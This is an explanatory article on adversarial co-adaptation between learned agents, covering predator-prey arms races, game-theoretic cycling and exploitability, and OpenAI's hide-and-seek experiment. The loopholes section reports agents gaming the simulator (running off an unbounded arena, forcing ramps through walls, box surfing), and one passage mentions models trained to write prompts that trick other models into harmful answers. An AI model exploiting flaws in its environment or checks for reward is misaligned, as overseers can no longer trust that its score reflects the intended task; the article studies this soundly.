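# Arms races between learned agents, and whether people can moderate them

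## What an arms race between learned agents is

An arms race between learned agents is a contest in which two computer programs learn by playing against each other, and each improvement by one makes the other's old strategy less effective. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case from OpenAI, a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to push boxes together into a fort and lock them in place, so the seekers, who had only learned to chase, could no longer see them. After much more play, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the fort and jump in over the wall. No one had programmed these strategies, and rewards depended only on who could see whom, so neither team earned anything for touching a box.

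Researchers set up such contests because competition can produce skills that nobody knows how to specify. This also makes the contests hard to supervise, since a designer who cannot predict the next counter-move cannot easily rule it out beforehand. This difficulty raises the question of whether people can moderate the process, by taking part in it or by controlling it from outside.

### Learning from an opponent

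In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick, usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy without supplying correct answers. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, and a training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. In the OpenAI game, the hiders earn 1 for every moment all of them are out of sight and lose 1 for every moment a seeker sees any of them. The seekers' reward is the hiders' reward with its sign reversed.

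This game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the two sides' rewards always add up to zero, with the small exception of a penalty for leaving the play area. One side can gain only if the other loses, so neither has a reason to cooperate. This makes experiments easier to interpret, because every result has a winner. Real conflicts are seldom zero-sum. In a war, for example, both sides can end up worse off than they began.

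A learner also needs opponents of roughly its own strength. If it always loses to a far stronger player or always beats a far weaker one, the reward carries almost no information about which actions were good. *Self-play* avoids this problem by having the agent play against current or past copies of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success of the method, and DeepMind later used self-play in its programs for Go and chess. Designers usually keep old copies among the opponents, because an agent that plays only its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones.

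*Co-adaptation* is the process in which two or more agents learn at once, each in response to the others' changes. In their survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) require that at least two parts of a system change over time and that each puts pressure on how the other changes next. A program that trains against a fixed opponent doesn't meet this requirement, however many games they play, because only the program is learning. Once it has found the best reply, it has nothing more to learn from that opponent. An *arms race*, as the term is used here, is adversarial co-adaptation, in which two sides have opposed aims and each side's advance puts pressure on the other to find a counter.

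### From predators and prey to programs

The idea of an arms race between learned agents comes from biology. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in predators changes which prey survive. This favours a counter-adaptation in the prey, which in turn changes what makes a good predator. They argued that this mutual pressure may lead to runaway escalation. They called a race asymmetric when the two sides do different jobs, like a cuckoo and its host, and symmetric when both do the same job, like males competing for mates. The same distinction applies to programs. Hide-and-seek is asymmetric because hiding and seeking take different skills, while two Go programs that train against each other are in a symmetric race.

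Dawkins and Krebs considered several ways an arms race could go besides runaway escalation. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither can improve by a small change, which Dawkins and Krebs thought had happened with flowers and bees. The race may also cycle endlessly.

They also had a view on who gets ahead. Their "life–dinner principle" starts from the fact that the prey runs for its life and the predator only for its dinner, and infers that selection should press harder on the prey. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put this into equations and found it easy to overturn. In their first model each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time and a share *p* of the attacks succeeds. Write *R* for the number of prey per predator,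 *m* for the predators' background death rate divided by that of the prey, and *b* for how sharply failed hunts raise a predator's risk of starving. Selection is then stronger on the prey only if

*b* < (*a* × *p*)² × *m* / *R*

If there is one attack per unit of time, half of the attacks succeed, and background death rates are equal, the principle holds for any *b* below 0.25 when there are as many predators as prey. With ten prey to each predator, the limit falls to 0.025. A deadly enemy that an animal rarely meets puts little pressure on it. For learned agents, a designer sets the penalty for defeat through the reward, and how often the two sides meet through the schedule of opponents.

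Biologists use the term "Red Queen" for the wider pattern in which species must keep adapting just to hold their place. Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes an arms race as one form of this pattern. In other forms, parasites may track whichever type of host is common at the time, so that types rise and fall in turn, or a victim may keep changing in kind while its exploiter follows. An arms race is what the paper calls the escalatory form, the only one in which each side gains by having more of some trait than the other. For example, a newt gains from having more toxin, and the snake that eats it gains from having more resistance.

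Even an escalating arms race can reverse if extreme traits do too much harm to the organisms that have them. Brockhurst and colleagues report experiments with a bacterium and a virus that infects it. In a nutrient-rich liquid the two escalate, but in soil they only fluctuate between types, probably because resistance slows the bacteria's growth more where food is scarce. Changing the surroundings was enough to change the course of the race, which is the closest parallel in biology to a designer changing the rules of a game. The parallel is imperfect because a bacterium's defences slow its growth, whereas a neural network's strategy is penalised only as much as the reward specifies.

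The Red Queen also makes progress hard to measure. If the hiders win half their games today and half after a month of training, both teams may have improved enormously, or neither may have improved. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) therefore distinguishes local progress, which is measured against current opponents, from historical progress, which also holds against earlier opponents, and global progress, which holds against opponents the agent has never met. An agent can make local progress for a long time while getting worse against all other opponents.

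Hillis (1990) applied the idea to computing in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. He was evolving sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, but simulated evolution tended to get stuck at solutions that no small change would improve. He added "parasites", a second population of test lists that evolved against the networks, and their pressure kept the search from getting stuck. Reynolds, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, evolved control programs for simulated vehicles by having them chase one another. Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races arise in artificial evolution in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. They warned that a steady rise in complexity is not guaranteed, because two populations can keep returning to the same few strategies.

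The word *autocurriculum* came later. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that trains a learner in stages, and a person normally designs it. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that learners generate themselves by adapting to one another. They illustrate it with a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much of it as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. An arms race is one source of an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues identify another in the difficulty a group has in keeping its own members cooperating, and they caution that an autocurriculum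 may repeat the same challenges forever.

The method is now used with language models. In work surveyed by Zong and colleagues, one model learns to write prompts that trick another into giving harmful answers, while the other learns to refuse such prompts. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) has language models write successive generations of programs that fight each other in the computer game Core War, to study arms races in isolation before they appear among real-world systems.

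### Two kinds of escalation

The word "escalation" covers two processes that are easy to confuse. *Strategic escalation* is growth in the skill or complexity of agents' strategies during training. The fort and the ramp in hide-and-seek are an example. The game did not become more violent as the players improved, because the worst thing a seeker could do to a hider throughout training was to see it.

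*Hostile escalation* is an increase in the severity of players' actions within a single game or crisis. For example, two simulated states in a border dispute might each follow a simple, fixed rule of answering any hostile act with a slightly harsher one. A protest leads to sanctions, the sanctions lead to a blockade, and the blockade leads to an air strike, even though neither state has learned anything.

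Either process can occur without the other, so evidence about one does not settle much about the other. How they are connected when both are present is an open question. Agents trained on a conflict game might learn that striking early and hard works, in which case more skill would mean more severity, but they could just as well learn that a credible threat lets them avoid fighting. The outcome probably depends on the rewards, especially on whether both sides can lose.

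Newspapers use "AI arms race" to mean something different: the competition between companies, or between states, to build the strongest AI systems first. The competitors are organisations run by people, and they compete through investment, hiring and product releases. Experiments on self-play offer little evidence about how that competition will go or how to restrain it.

### Where people can intervene

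*Moderation* here means any human act that keeps an escalation within bounds, slows it or reverses it. People can try to moderate by playing as the opponent, by changing the rules or the training, or by stepping in during play to make decisions and stop it. These three approaches need different standards of success.

A person who beats a learned agent proves that the agent has a weakness, but the win may do very little to moderate escalation. A defeat changes nothing in an agent whose policy is frozen, and an agent that is still learning may learn from it. Human play moderates strategic escalation when people can hold the agent's advantage down repeatedly, including after it has trained on the games it lost. In a crisis game, the standard is instead that the exchange should end at a lower level of severity with a person in one of the seats than with agents in both.

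Designers intervene earlier, before training or between rounds of training. They can change the rules, the reward, the choice of opponents, or the reference behaviour that an agent must stay fairly close to. Removing the ramps from the hide-and-seek arena eliminates the ramp strategy immediately, but the seekers may still find another way in. Judging such a change therefore requires comparing training with it to training without it. The unwanted strategy should stay away, or the severity should stay lower, while the agent can still do the job it was built for. The effect should also hold against opponents that took no part in the training, since restraint towards familiar partners may not extend to strangers.

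The remaining possibility is for a person to intervene while the game is running, by approving or vetoing each serious move, or by switching the system off. The person must notice the escalation, have a control that works, and use it before an irreversible move. Success means a milder outcome than the system would have reached unattended, so an official who approves every step of an escalation has not moderated it. False alarms must also be rare enough that the operator keeps paying attention and the system remains useful.

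Several kinds of study bear on whether people can meet these standards. Game theory comes first because it shows in which games a race must settle and in which it can cycle forever. It usually assumes that players find the best reply, which real networks only approximate. Experiments in which both sides learn, chiefly hide-and-seek, come next. They show what agents actually do in a particular environment, usually with no person involved. Work on attack and defence in Go then focuses on one strong program and the opponents trained specifically to beat it.

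The evidence that follows involves people. Matches against learned agents test people as opponents, and studies of altered rules, rewards and training data test them as designers. Crisis games, played by people or language models, are the main source on hostile escalation, although no player faces a real war. The last group of evidence is records of deployed systems that someone had to stop, whether or not they did so in time. The stakes and delays in these cases are real, but no one can rerun the event without the operator to learn what difference the operator made.

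## What game theory predicts

Whether two agents that learn against each other keep improving, cycle or settle depends on both the game and how they learn. A version of hide-and-seek small enough to solve by hand shows how two learners can cycle forever even though the game has an equilibrium. A hider picks one of three places, and at the same time a seeker picks one to search. The seeker wins if the picks match, and otherwise the hider wins. There are no boxes or ramps, so the players can learn only how often to use each place.

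### Circling around an equilibrium

Let the hider use the places with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and let the seeker search them with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. The seeker then finds the hider with probability

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃

If the hider picks each place a third of the time, this sum is 1/3 whatever the seeker does, because the *q*'s add up to one. The hider can't guarantee anything better, because any other mix uses some place more than a third of the time, and a seeker that knows the hider's habits can search there. The same reasoning applies to the seeker, since searching one place less often than the others gives the hider a safer place to hide.

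When both agents choose uniformly at random, neither can gain by changing its strategy if the other doesn't change. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. An arms race in this game ought to end there, with the seeker winning one game in three.

Players who learn may never reach an equilibrium. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent, and a simple way to learn is for the players to take turns switching to one. Suppose the hider always uses the first place and the seeker always searches the third. The seeker learns to search the first place and now wins every game. The hider moves to the second place and wins every game until the seeker follows. The hider moves to the third place, the seeker follows again, and the hider returns to the first. After six changes, both players are back where they began. Each change turned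 certain defeat into certain victory for the player who made it, so local progress, in Simione and Nolfi's sense, was as large as it could be, but neither player got any better at the game.

A neural network usually shifts its probabilities a little at a time instead of jumping to the best response, but small steps alone do not stop the circling. The pair's squared distance from equilibrium is the sum of the squared differences between each of the six probabilities and 1/3. Suppose that in every round the seeker shifts towards the places the hider overuses, while the hider shifts away from the places the seeker overuses, each by a step size η times the amount of overuse. Each round then multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², until some probability reaches zero. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a round. Policy-gradient methods, the standard algorithms for nudging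 a network towards actions that brought more reward, have the same problem. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) states that these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically when the players move simultaneously or hide information from each other.

### Exploitability

Win rates don't reveal this, because they swing between 0 and 100% for as long as the chase lasts. A better measure is *exploitability*, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains than it would against optimal play. Take a hider who uses the three places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A seeker who knows this always searches the first place and succeeds half the time. Against optimal play the seeker would succeed only 1/3 of the time, so the hider's exploitability is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or one extra defeat in six games. A hider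 who always uses the same place has an exploitability of 2/3. The hider's exploitability stays at 2/3 throughout the six-step chase, which shows that nothing improved.

Conventions differ between papers. Rudolph and colleagues average over the two roles, so their formula gives 1/12 for the lopsided hider paired with a seeker who searches uniformly.

Exploiting an opponent's weakness can expose an agent to a larger loss. The seeker who always searches the first place finds the lopsided hider 1/2 of the time, which is 1/6 more than uniform searching guarantees. If the hider notices and stops going there, the seeker's success rate drops to zero, which is 1/3 below that guarantee. An agent trained only to beat one opponent can therefore be very effective against that opponent and poor against everyone else.

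Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response over the entire game, which is infeasible for Go. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this calculation in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including liar's dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. For larger games, researchers can train an adversary and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might win more.

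### Responding to the average

One remedy for circling, *fictitious play*, dates from 1951. Each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play instead of its latest strategy. In the three-place game, the seeker searches the place the hider has used most, and the hider picks the place the seeker has searched least.

Suppose both players start with the first place and settle ties by taking the lowest-numbered place. After ten rounds the hider has used the first place once, the second three times and the third six times, and a seeker who knew those frequencies could win 60% of games. After a hundred rounds the counts are 29, 37 and 34, and the best seeker's success rate is 37%, so exploitability has fallen from about 0.27 to 0.04. The best seeker's success rate sometimes rises along the way, as it does from 43% to 48% between rounds 30 and 33, but the overall decline continues.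 When the hider overuses a place, the seeker searches there more often until the hider goes elsewhere, and each new round changes the long-run average less than the one before.

The players never stop adapting to each other. From round 89 to round 100, this hider picks the third place every time, so its current strategy is as exploitable as ever. Only the average of its past strategies has improved. To play that average, an agent must choose one of its past strategies at random before each game. For a neural network, this means keeping all the old networks or training another one to imitate the mixture.

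In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of this average is guaranteed to approach zero. The guarantee gives little indication of how quickly this happens, and with neural networks, computing each response takes a complete training run.

### What ratings capture and what they miss

In a sprint, a runner who gets faster does better against everybody, so training against any one opponent helps against all the others. Such a game is *transitive*, and one rating per player is enough to predict the results. A game is *non-transitive* when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others.

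An agent's score in a pairing is its win rate minus 50 percentage points, and its rating is its average score against the whole group, itself included. The rating part of a result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the rest is cyclic. If X beats Y in 80% of games, Y beats Z in 80%, and X and Z are even, the ratings of X, Y and Z are 10, 0 and −10.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Win rate from ratings | Cyclic remainder |
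|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Y against Z | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| X against Z | 50% | 70% | −20 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors that the ranking doesn't show. X looks like the best player, but Z does much better against X than the ranking suggests.

Hide-and-seek is asymmetric, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The usual fix is to have every agent play once in each role. In the three-place game, an agent with a fixed hiding place and a fixed searching place then finds a third of all such opponents, and a third of them find it. Its rating is zero, as is every other agent's, including one that plays the equilibrium. The game is entirely cyclic, so an arms race cannot raise an agent's rating.

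Most games that people play combine differences in overall skill with styles that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that if height stands for skill and width for the number of styles that form cycles, these games are narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top. On this view, cycles are mostly a problem for mediocre players, and strong players can keep improving with little circling.

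In the proof that the middle is wide, two Go players identify themselves by how they fill their own halves of the board, then play out whatever result a table assigns to that pair. The board is large enough for this method to produce a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though nobody trying to win would play them.

The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games. For most of them, they sampled about 1,000 agents by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, then grouped agents of similar strength. The groups were largest at middling strength and small near the top. However, the test used Go on a 3×3 board, and the sampled programs had not trained to beat one another. Such a sample could easily miss a rare strategy whose only merit is beating the champion. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems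 dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Researchers later produced an example at the top of the scale in full-sized Go by training adversaries that beat a superhuman program but lose to amateurs.

### Other ways to stall

Circling is one way for co-adaptation to fail. Another is the loss of learning signal in one-sided matches, which self-play avoids by keeping the two sides even. The Elo rating system, which chess players use, shows how gradually the signal fades. It puts the chance that agent *v* beats agent *w* at

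*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))))

where *f* is an agent's rating and α sets the scale. A small gain in rating changes *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of games, so the learning signal is some 25 times weaker.

An agent can also specialise too narrowly. In the chase around three places, each seeker always catches the current hider but never catches the next one. The same problem can be harder to see in a larger game, where a network may learn to exploit its training partner's habits and lose skills that it would need against other opponents.

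In the remaining failure, both sides stop improving while still weak. Ficici and Pollack described such outcomes in 1998 as "mediocre stable states". Suppose the hider and the seeker both use only the first two places, each half the time. Neither can do better using those two places, so learning stops with the seeker winning half the games. A new hider could use the third place and never lose to this seeker. In games between the original two players, this looks just like equilibrium, because the win rate is steady and neither side is changing.

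### Populations of opponents

One solution is to keep a collection of past strategies and search the whole game for something that beats a mixture of them. In each round, the *double oracle* method, from 2003, finds the equilibrium of a smaller game limited to the strategies collected so far, computes the best response to that equilibrium from the full game, and adds that response to the collection.

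If each player in the three-place game starts with only the first place, the hider adds the second and the seeker adds it in reply. The equilibrium of this smaller game is the mediocre one just described, in which each player uses each of the two places half the time. The hider's best response to it in the full game is the third place, so the hider adds that and the seeker follows. Both collections now contain all three places, and the equilibrium is to choose among them uniformly. The players add places in the same order as in the endless chase, but here they reach the full game's equilibrium because neither discards old strategies.

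Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) extends this to games too large for exact calculation. It trains each new response with reinforcement learning and fills in the table of results by playing the stored agents against each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) describes PSRO as a generalisation of both fictitious play and double oracle, because the designer can choose how to weight the stored opponents. DeepMind's StarCraft league, a structured pool of agents that included some trained to exploit others, belongs to the same tradition. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) reports faster convergence with a stricter notion of equilibrium that must also hold in later stages of the game.

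Balduzzi and colleagues compared plain self-play with three versions of PSRO on two strongly cyclic games. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by putting more coins there. The best version trained each agent only against opponents that it already beat or tied with. When an agent trains against opponents that beat it, it drifts towards the middle of the strategy space (rock, trained against paper, becomes more like scissors), and the population loses variety. However, training only against beaten or tied opponents can fill the population with narrow specialists.

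Plain self-play did worst, but the comparison used only its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent self-play had produced, that group slightly outperformed two of the three PSRO versions in Blotto, although it still came last in the other game. So part of the benefit of a population may come from keeping old agents.

### The case for plain self-play

Training populations of agents takes a lot of compute, and several recent results suggest that populations may be unnecessary. Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms on their five games and computed how exploitable the resulting agents were. Four specialised methods, including PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play, failed to outperform three ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the ordinary methods probably looked bad in earlier work because researchers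 had tuned them poorly, and in particular had used too little regularisation.

Regularisation here means a term in the training objective that pulls the policy towards some reference, often random play. In the three-place game with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% a round without regularisation. With a pull towards uniform choice a tenth as strong as the push from an equal deviation by the opponent, it shrinks by about 1% a round. A larger step needs a stronger pull. If the step size rises to 0.5 and the pull stays the same, the squared distance grows by about 15% a round.

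In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build a program for Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces. Training begins with large steps and a strong pull toward random play, then reduces both together. The pull has to weaken because random play is usually far from the equilibrium, unlike in the three-place game. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the program won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the most decorated Stratego player.

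In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) divide earlier systems into an inner loop, which trains one policy, and an outer loop, which chooses its opponents. They ask whether a well-tuned inner loop is enough. Their agent plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. It trained only against its current self and reached first place on the public ladder.

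The training was not entirely plain, though, because it included a bonus for unpredictability. It also began with the two players' bases only a few squares apart and moved them farther apart in stages, because a beginner that starts at the full distance almost never wins and so gets no signal. The deployed network was a running average of the parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves skills against opponents the agent no longer meets, which was also the purpose of keeping old opponents. They have shown that an agent can reach this level without playing its past selves, but it is less clear that it could do so without averaging in their parameters.

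There are reasons not to dismiss populations yet. Rudolph and colleagues used five games in their comparison, four of them closely related, and stopped each run at ten million steps. They tested only the original form of PSRO, which has dozens of successors, and they say they have not established their hypothesis. Stratego and Generals.io are too big for anyone to compute exploitability exactly, so the evidence from those games is a strong record against people, which does not rule out a weakness that a specialist could find.

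### Language models as hiders

Equilibrium play in a hiding game requires a policy that can randomise. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested whether language models can do this. A model received a list of hiding places and the history of the game, then chose a place. The seeker was a simple program that read the probabilities the model gave to each place and searched the most likely one. The figure West and Potts give for ideal play implies seven places, so a hider choosing uniformly at random would lose 14.3% of the time.

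They used Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the others were trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Tulu is a family of openly published recipes for that further training. The table gives the share of rounds in which the seeker found the model.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
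| Base | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Llama-Instruct | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| Tulu, example answers | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Tulu, preferred answers | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu, full recipe | 77.6% | 66.8% |

Further training made every model easier to find. The seeker found the larger Llama-Instruct about 55 percentage points more often than it would have found a hider choosing uniformly at random, compared with 10 points for the base version. In rock-paper-scissors, the models with further training also became more predictable after a win or a tie, as people often do.

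This measures exploitability and is not an arms race, because neither side was learning. A real opponent could not read the model's probabilities and would have to infer them from play. The models date from 2024, and one that can run code could pick its hiding place at random. West and Potts suggest that the predictability may be good for safety, because mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

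### What the theorems assume

The guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle assume that each player finds a true best response, but reinforcement learning only finds a strategy that is usually better than the last one. In a game with three hiding places, for example, if training never discovers the third, double oracle stops with two and reports an equilibrium, even though an outside opponent could exploit the missing one.

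The theorems also guarantee success only in the long run. Double oracle can need an enormous number of rounds, and a laboratory can complete only a limited number when each is a training run. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a large enough population will keep improving, but the required size depends on the game's maximum width, and there is no practical way to measure that without working through the entire game. Fictitious play averages behaviour by drawing one old strategy for each game. Averaging the parameters of networks, as the Generals.io agent does, uses far fewer computing resources, but it produces a new network whose behaviour need not be the average of the old networks' behaviour, so the theorem does not cover it.

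The assumption that matters most outside board games is that there are two players with exactly opposed interests. In that case an equilibrium strategy protects its user against any opponent, so low exploitability is a sensible goal. The protection disappears once both sides can lose. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a driver who follows one perfectly will still crash into a driver who follows the other.

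## The hide-and-seek experiment

OpenAI's hide-and-seek has far too many strategies to list in advance, unlike the game with three hiding places, and its designers failed to foresee some of the best ones. Baker and colleagues released the experiment in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It is old by the standards of the field, and its agents started from random networks, whereas many agents today start from a model already trained on much of the web. But it is still an unusually detailed record of a long strategic escalation.

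### The rules and the training

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in a square arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena also contains two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated. An agent can move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

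A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, or 40% of the game, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 if all three are hidden and −1 if any of them is seen, and every seeker gets the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an area 18 metres square gets −10.

Each agent receives the position, speed and size of whatever is in front of it and in plain view, plus 30 distance readings from all around it, but no images. All agents on both teams share one network, whose input also includes which side it is playing. Baker and colleagues found that separate networks went through the same phases but needed more games.

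The agents learned through self-play, using a standard policy-gradient algorithm. During training, a second network, called a critic, estimated how well a game was going. Because the critic has no part in play, the designers gave it information about the entire arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When they restricted it to what the agents could see, training with the same amount of computing never got beyond the third of the six phases.

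### Six phases

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began using the preparation time to build locked forts. A seeker cannot see through a box or unlock one that the hiders have locked, so chasing well no longer helped.

This gave the seekers a reason to use the ramps, which had been of little use while the hiders were in the open. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn how. A ramp helps only if a seeker grabs it, drags it to the fort, climbs it and jumps in, and an agent that acts mostly at random will rarely complete the whole sequence. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to find a defence, probably because they already knew how to drag and lock things. They moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building the fort.

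Baker and colleagues thought the race would end at this point, since the seekers could no longer move a ramp. But seekers could still climb a locked ramp. After about 380 million games in total, they learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. In this simulator an agent can push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. The researchers called this "box surfing". The hiders' defence made it possible by leaving the ramps standing where seekers could climb them.

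The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes and ramps before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this happened after 458 million games.

No new strategy appeared for about 270 million games between the ramp defence and box surfing, more than half of the training up to the final phase. Anyone who stopped the experiment during that time would have concluded that the hiders had won. An observer can't tell from such a gap whether the race has ended or the next move is just very hard to find.

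The hiders' reward was still falling in the last phase after they had discovered the defence against surfing, so they did not clearly win it. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock everything, because there can be nine boxes and two ramps to lock in 96 steps. Extra hiders helped, but much less than in proportion to their number. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three 36% more.

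### Why the reward curves mislead

As in any Red Queen race, a flat reward curve can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The surf defence is stranger, because the hiders had gained a useful skill while their reward was falling. Someone looking only at the curve would have thought they were getting worse.

Ratings such as Elo can show whether an agent is improving relative to its earlier versions, but not whether it has found a new strategy or improved an old one. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how objects were moved and locked. When the hiders learned to build forts, they locked more boxes during preparation, and when the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more during the rest of the game.

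These counts also miss some differences in behaviour. The total distance a ramp travels is the same whether an agent drags it towards the fort or away from it. Box surfing, the strategy that surprised the designers most, showed up only as a slight increase in box movement, so someone watching the statistics for signs of trouble could easily have missed it. Watching the games would have been difficult too, because training reached the ramp defence after 132.3 million games in 34 hours, or about 1,080 a second.

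A variant of the game shows more clearly how the advantage shifted between the two sides. Baker and colleagues put food in the centre of the arena, which the hiders could eat for extra reward as long as all of them were hidden. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, then rose when the hiders learned to build forts. It levelled off once the seekers used ramps and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against them. This pattern is expected if each strategy undermined the one before. However, the amount of food eaten doesn't show whether the late agents could still beat the early ones. Testing that requires direct matches between them.

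### What the agents had learned

To test whether the race had produced more general abilities, Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks. In most of them, they took the network trained on hide-and-seek, reset its final layer and trained it on the new task. They compared it with a network that started from scratch and with one they had previously rewarded for reaching situations it had rarely seen.

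The hide-and-seek network learned faster and scored higher on three of the five tasks:

- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order that the agent had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites

The margins were small. In the fourth task, an agent watched boxes disappear behind walls and had to say how many had gone each way. The network trained to explore did slightly better at this than the hide-and-seek agents. The last task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the hide-and-seek agents had spent hundreds of millions of games around forts, they reached the same score as the network that started from scratch and took slightly longer.

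Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were so entangled with the original game that they were hard to reuse. The method may have added to the difficulty. Resetting the final layer removes the part of the network that turns its internal state into actions, so the agents could have had a skill and lost it in the reset.

Comparing networks from different phases also gives mixed results. On the task of locking a box and returning, performance improved with each phase, and a network from the sixth did 20% better than one from the first. Agents in the first phase were excellent at counting hidden boxes, but later agents lost this ability. On the building tasks, a network from the first phase, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. So six rounds of escalation improved the agents' memory for places but not their general building ability.

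Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to let them solve new problems, as people and higher animals can. The five tests suggest that this experiment mostly fitted its agents to one niche.

### Loopholes and how the designers dealt with them

The agents were good at finding mistakes in the simulated world. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of the arena that had no boundaries. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won this way, but OpenAI's own list of surprises, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, describes endless running as rare. The designers added walls around the arena and a penalty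 for leaving it.

That change stopped the hiders from running away, but it probably made the arms race longer. If the hiders win every game by running away, the seekers get no learning signal. Once the hiders had to stay, they needed forts, and the rest of the arms race followed. A rule that stops one form of escalation can therefore make another worthwhile.

Other loopholes involved the ramps. Hiders found they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Tech Monitor reported that seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues list exploits of this kind among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

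Box surfing also depended on a quirk of the simulator, but the designers left it in and counted it as the fifth phase. If they had required agents to be on the ground to push, the race might well have ended with the ramp defence, as they originally expected. The total of six phases therefore depends partly on which loopholes they decided to close.

### Conditions for a long race

The agents needed scale as well as competition to go through all six phases. Each update of the network averaged over a batch of 64,000 ten-step pieces of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach the ramp defence, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 they did not reach it. Baker and colleagues say that these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's 2019 blog post says only that they didn't reach the fourth phase in the number of games allotted. Longer training might have got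 them there.

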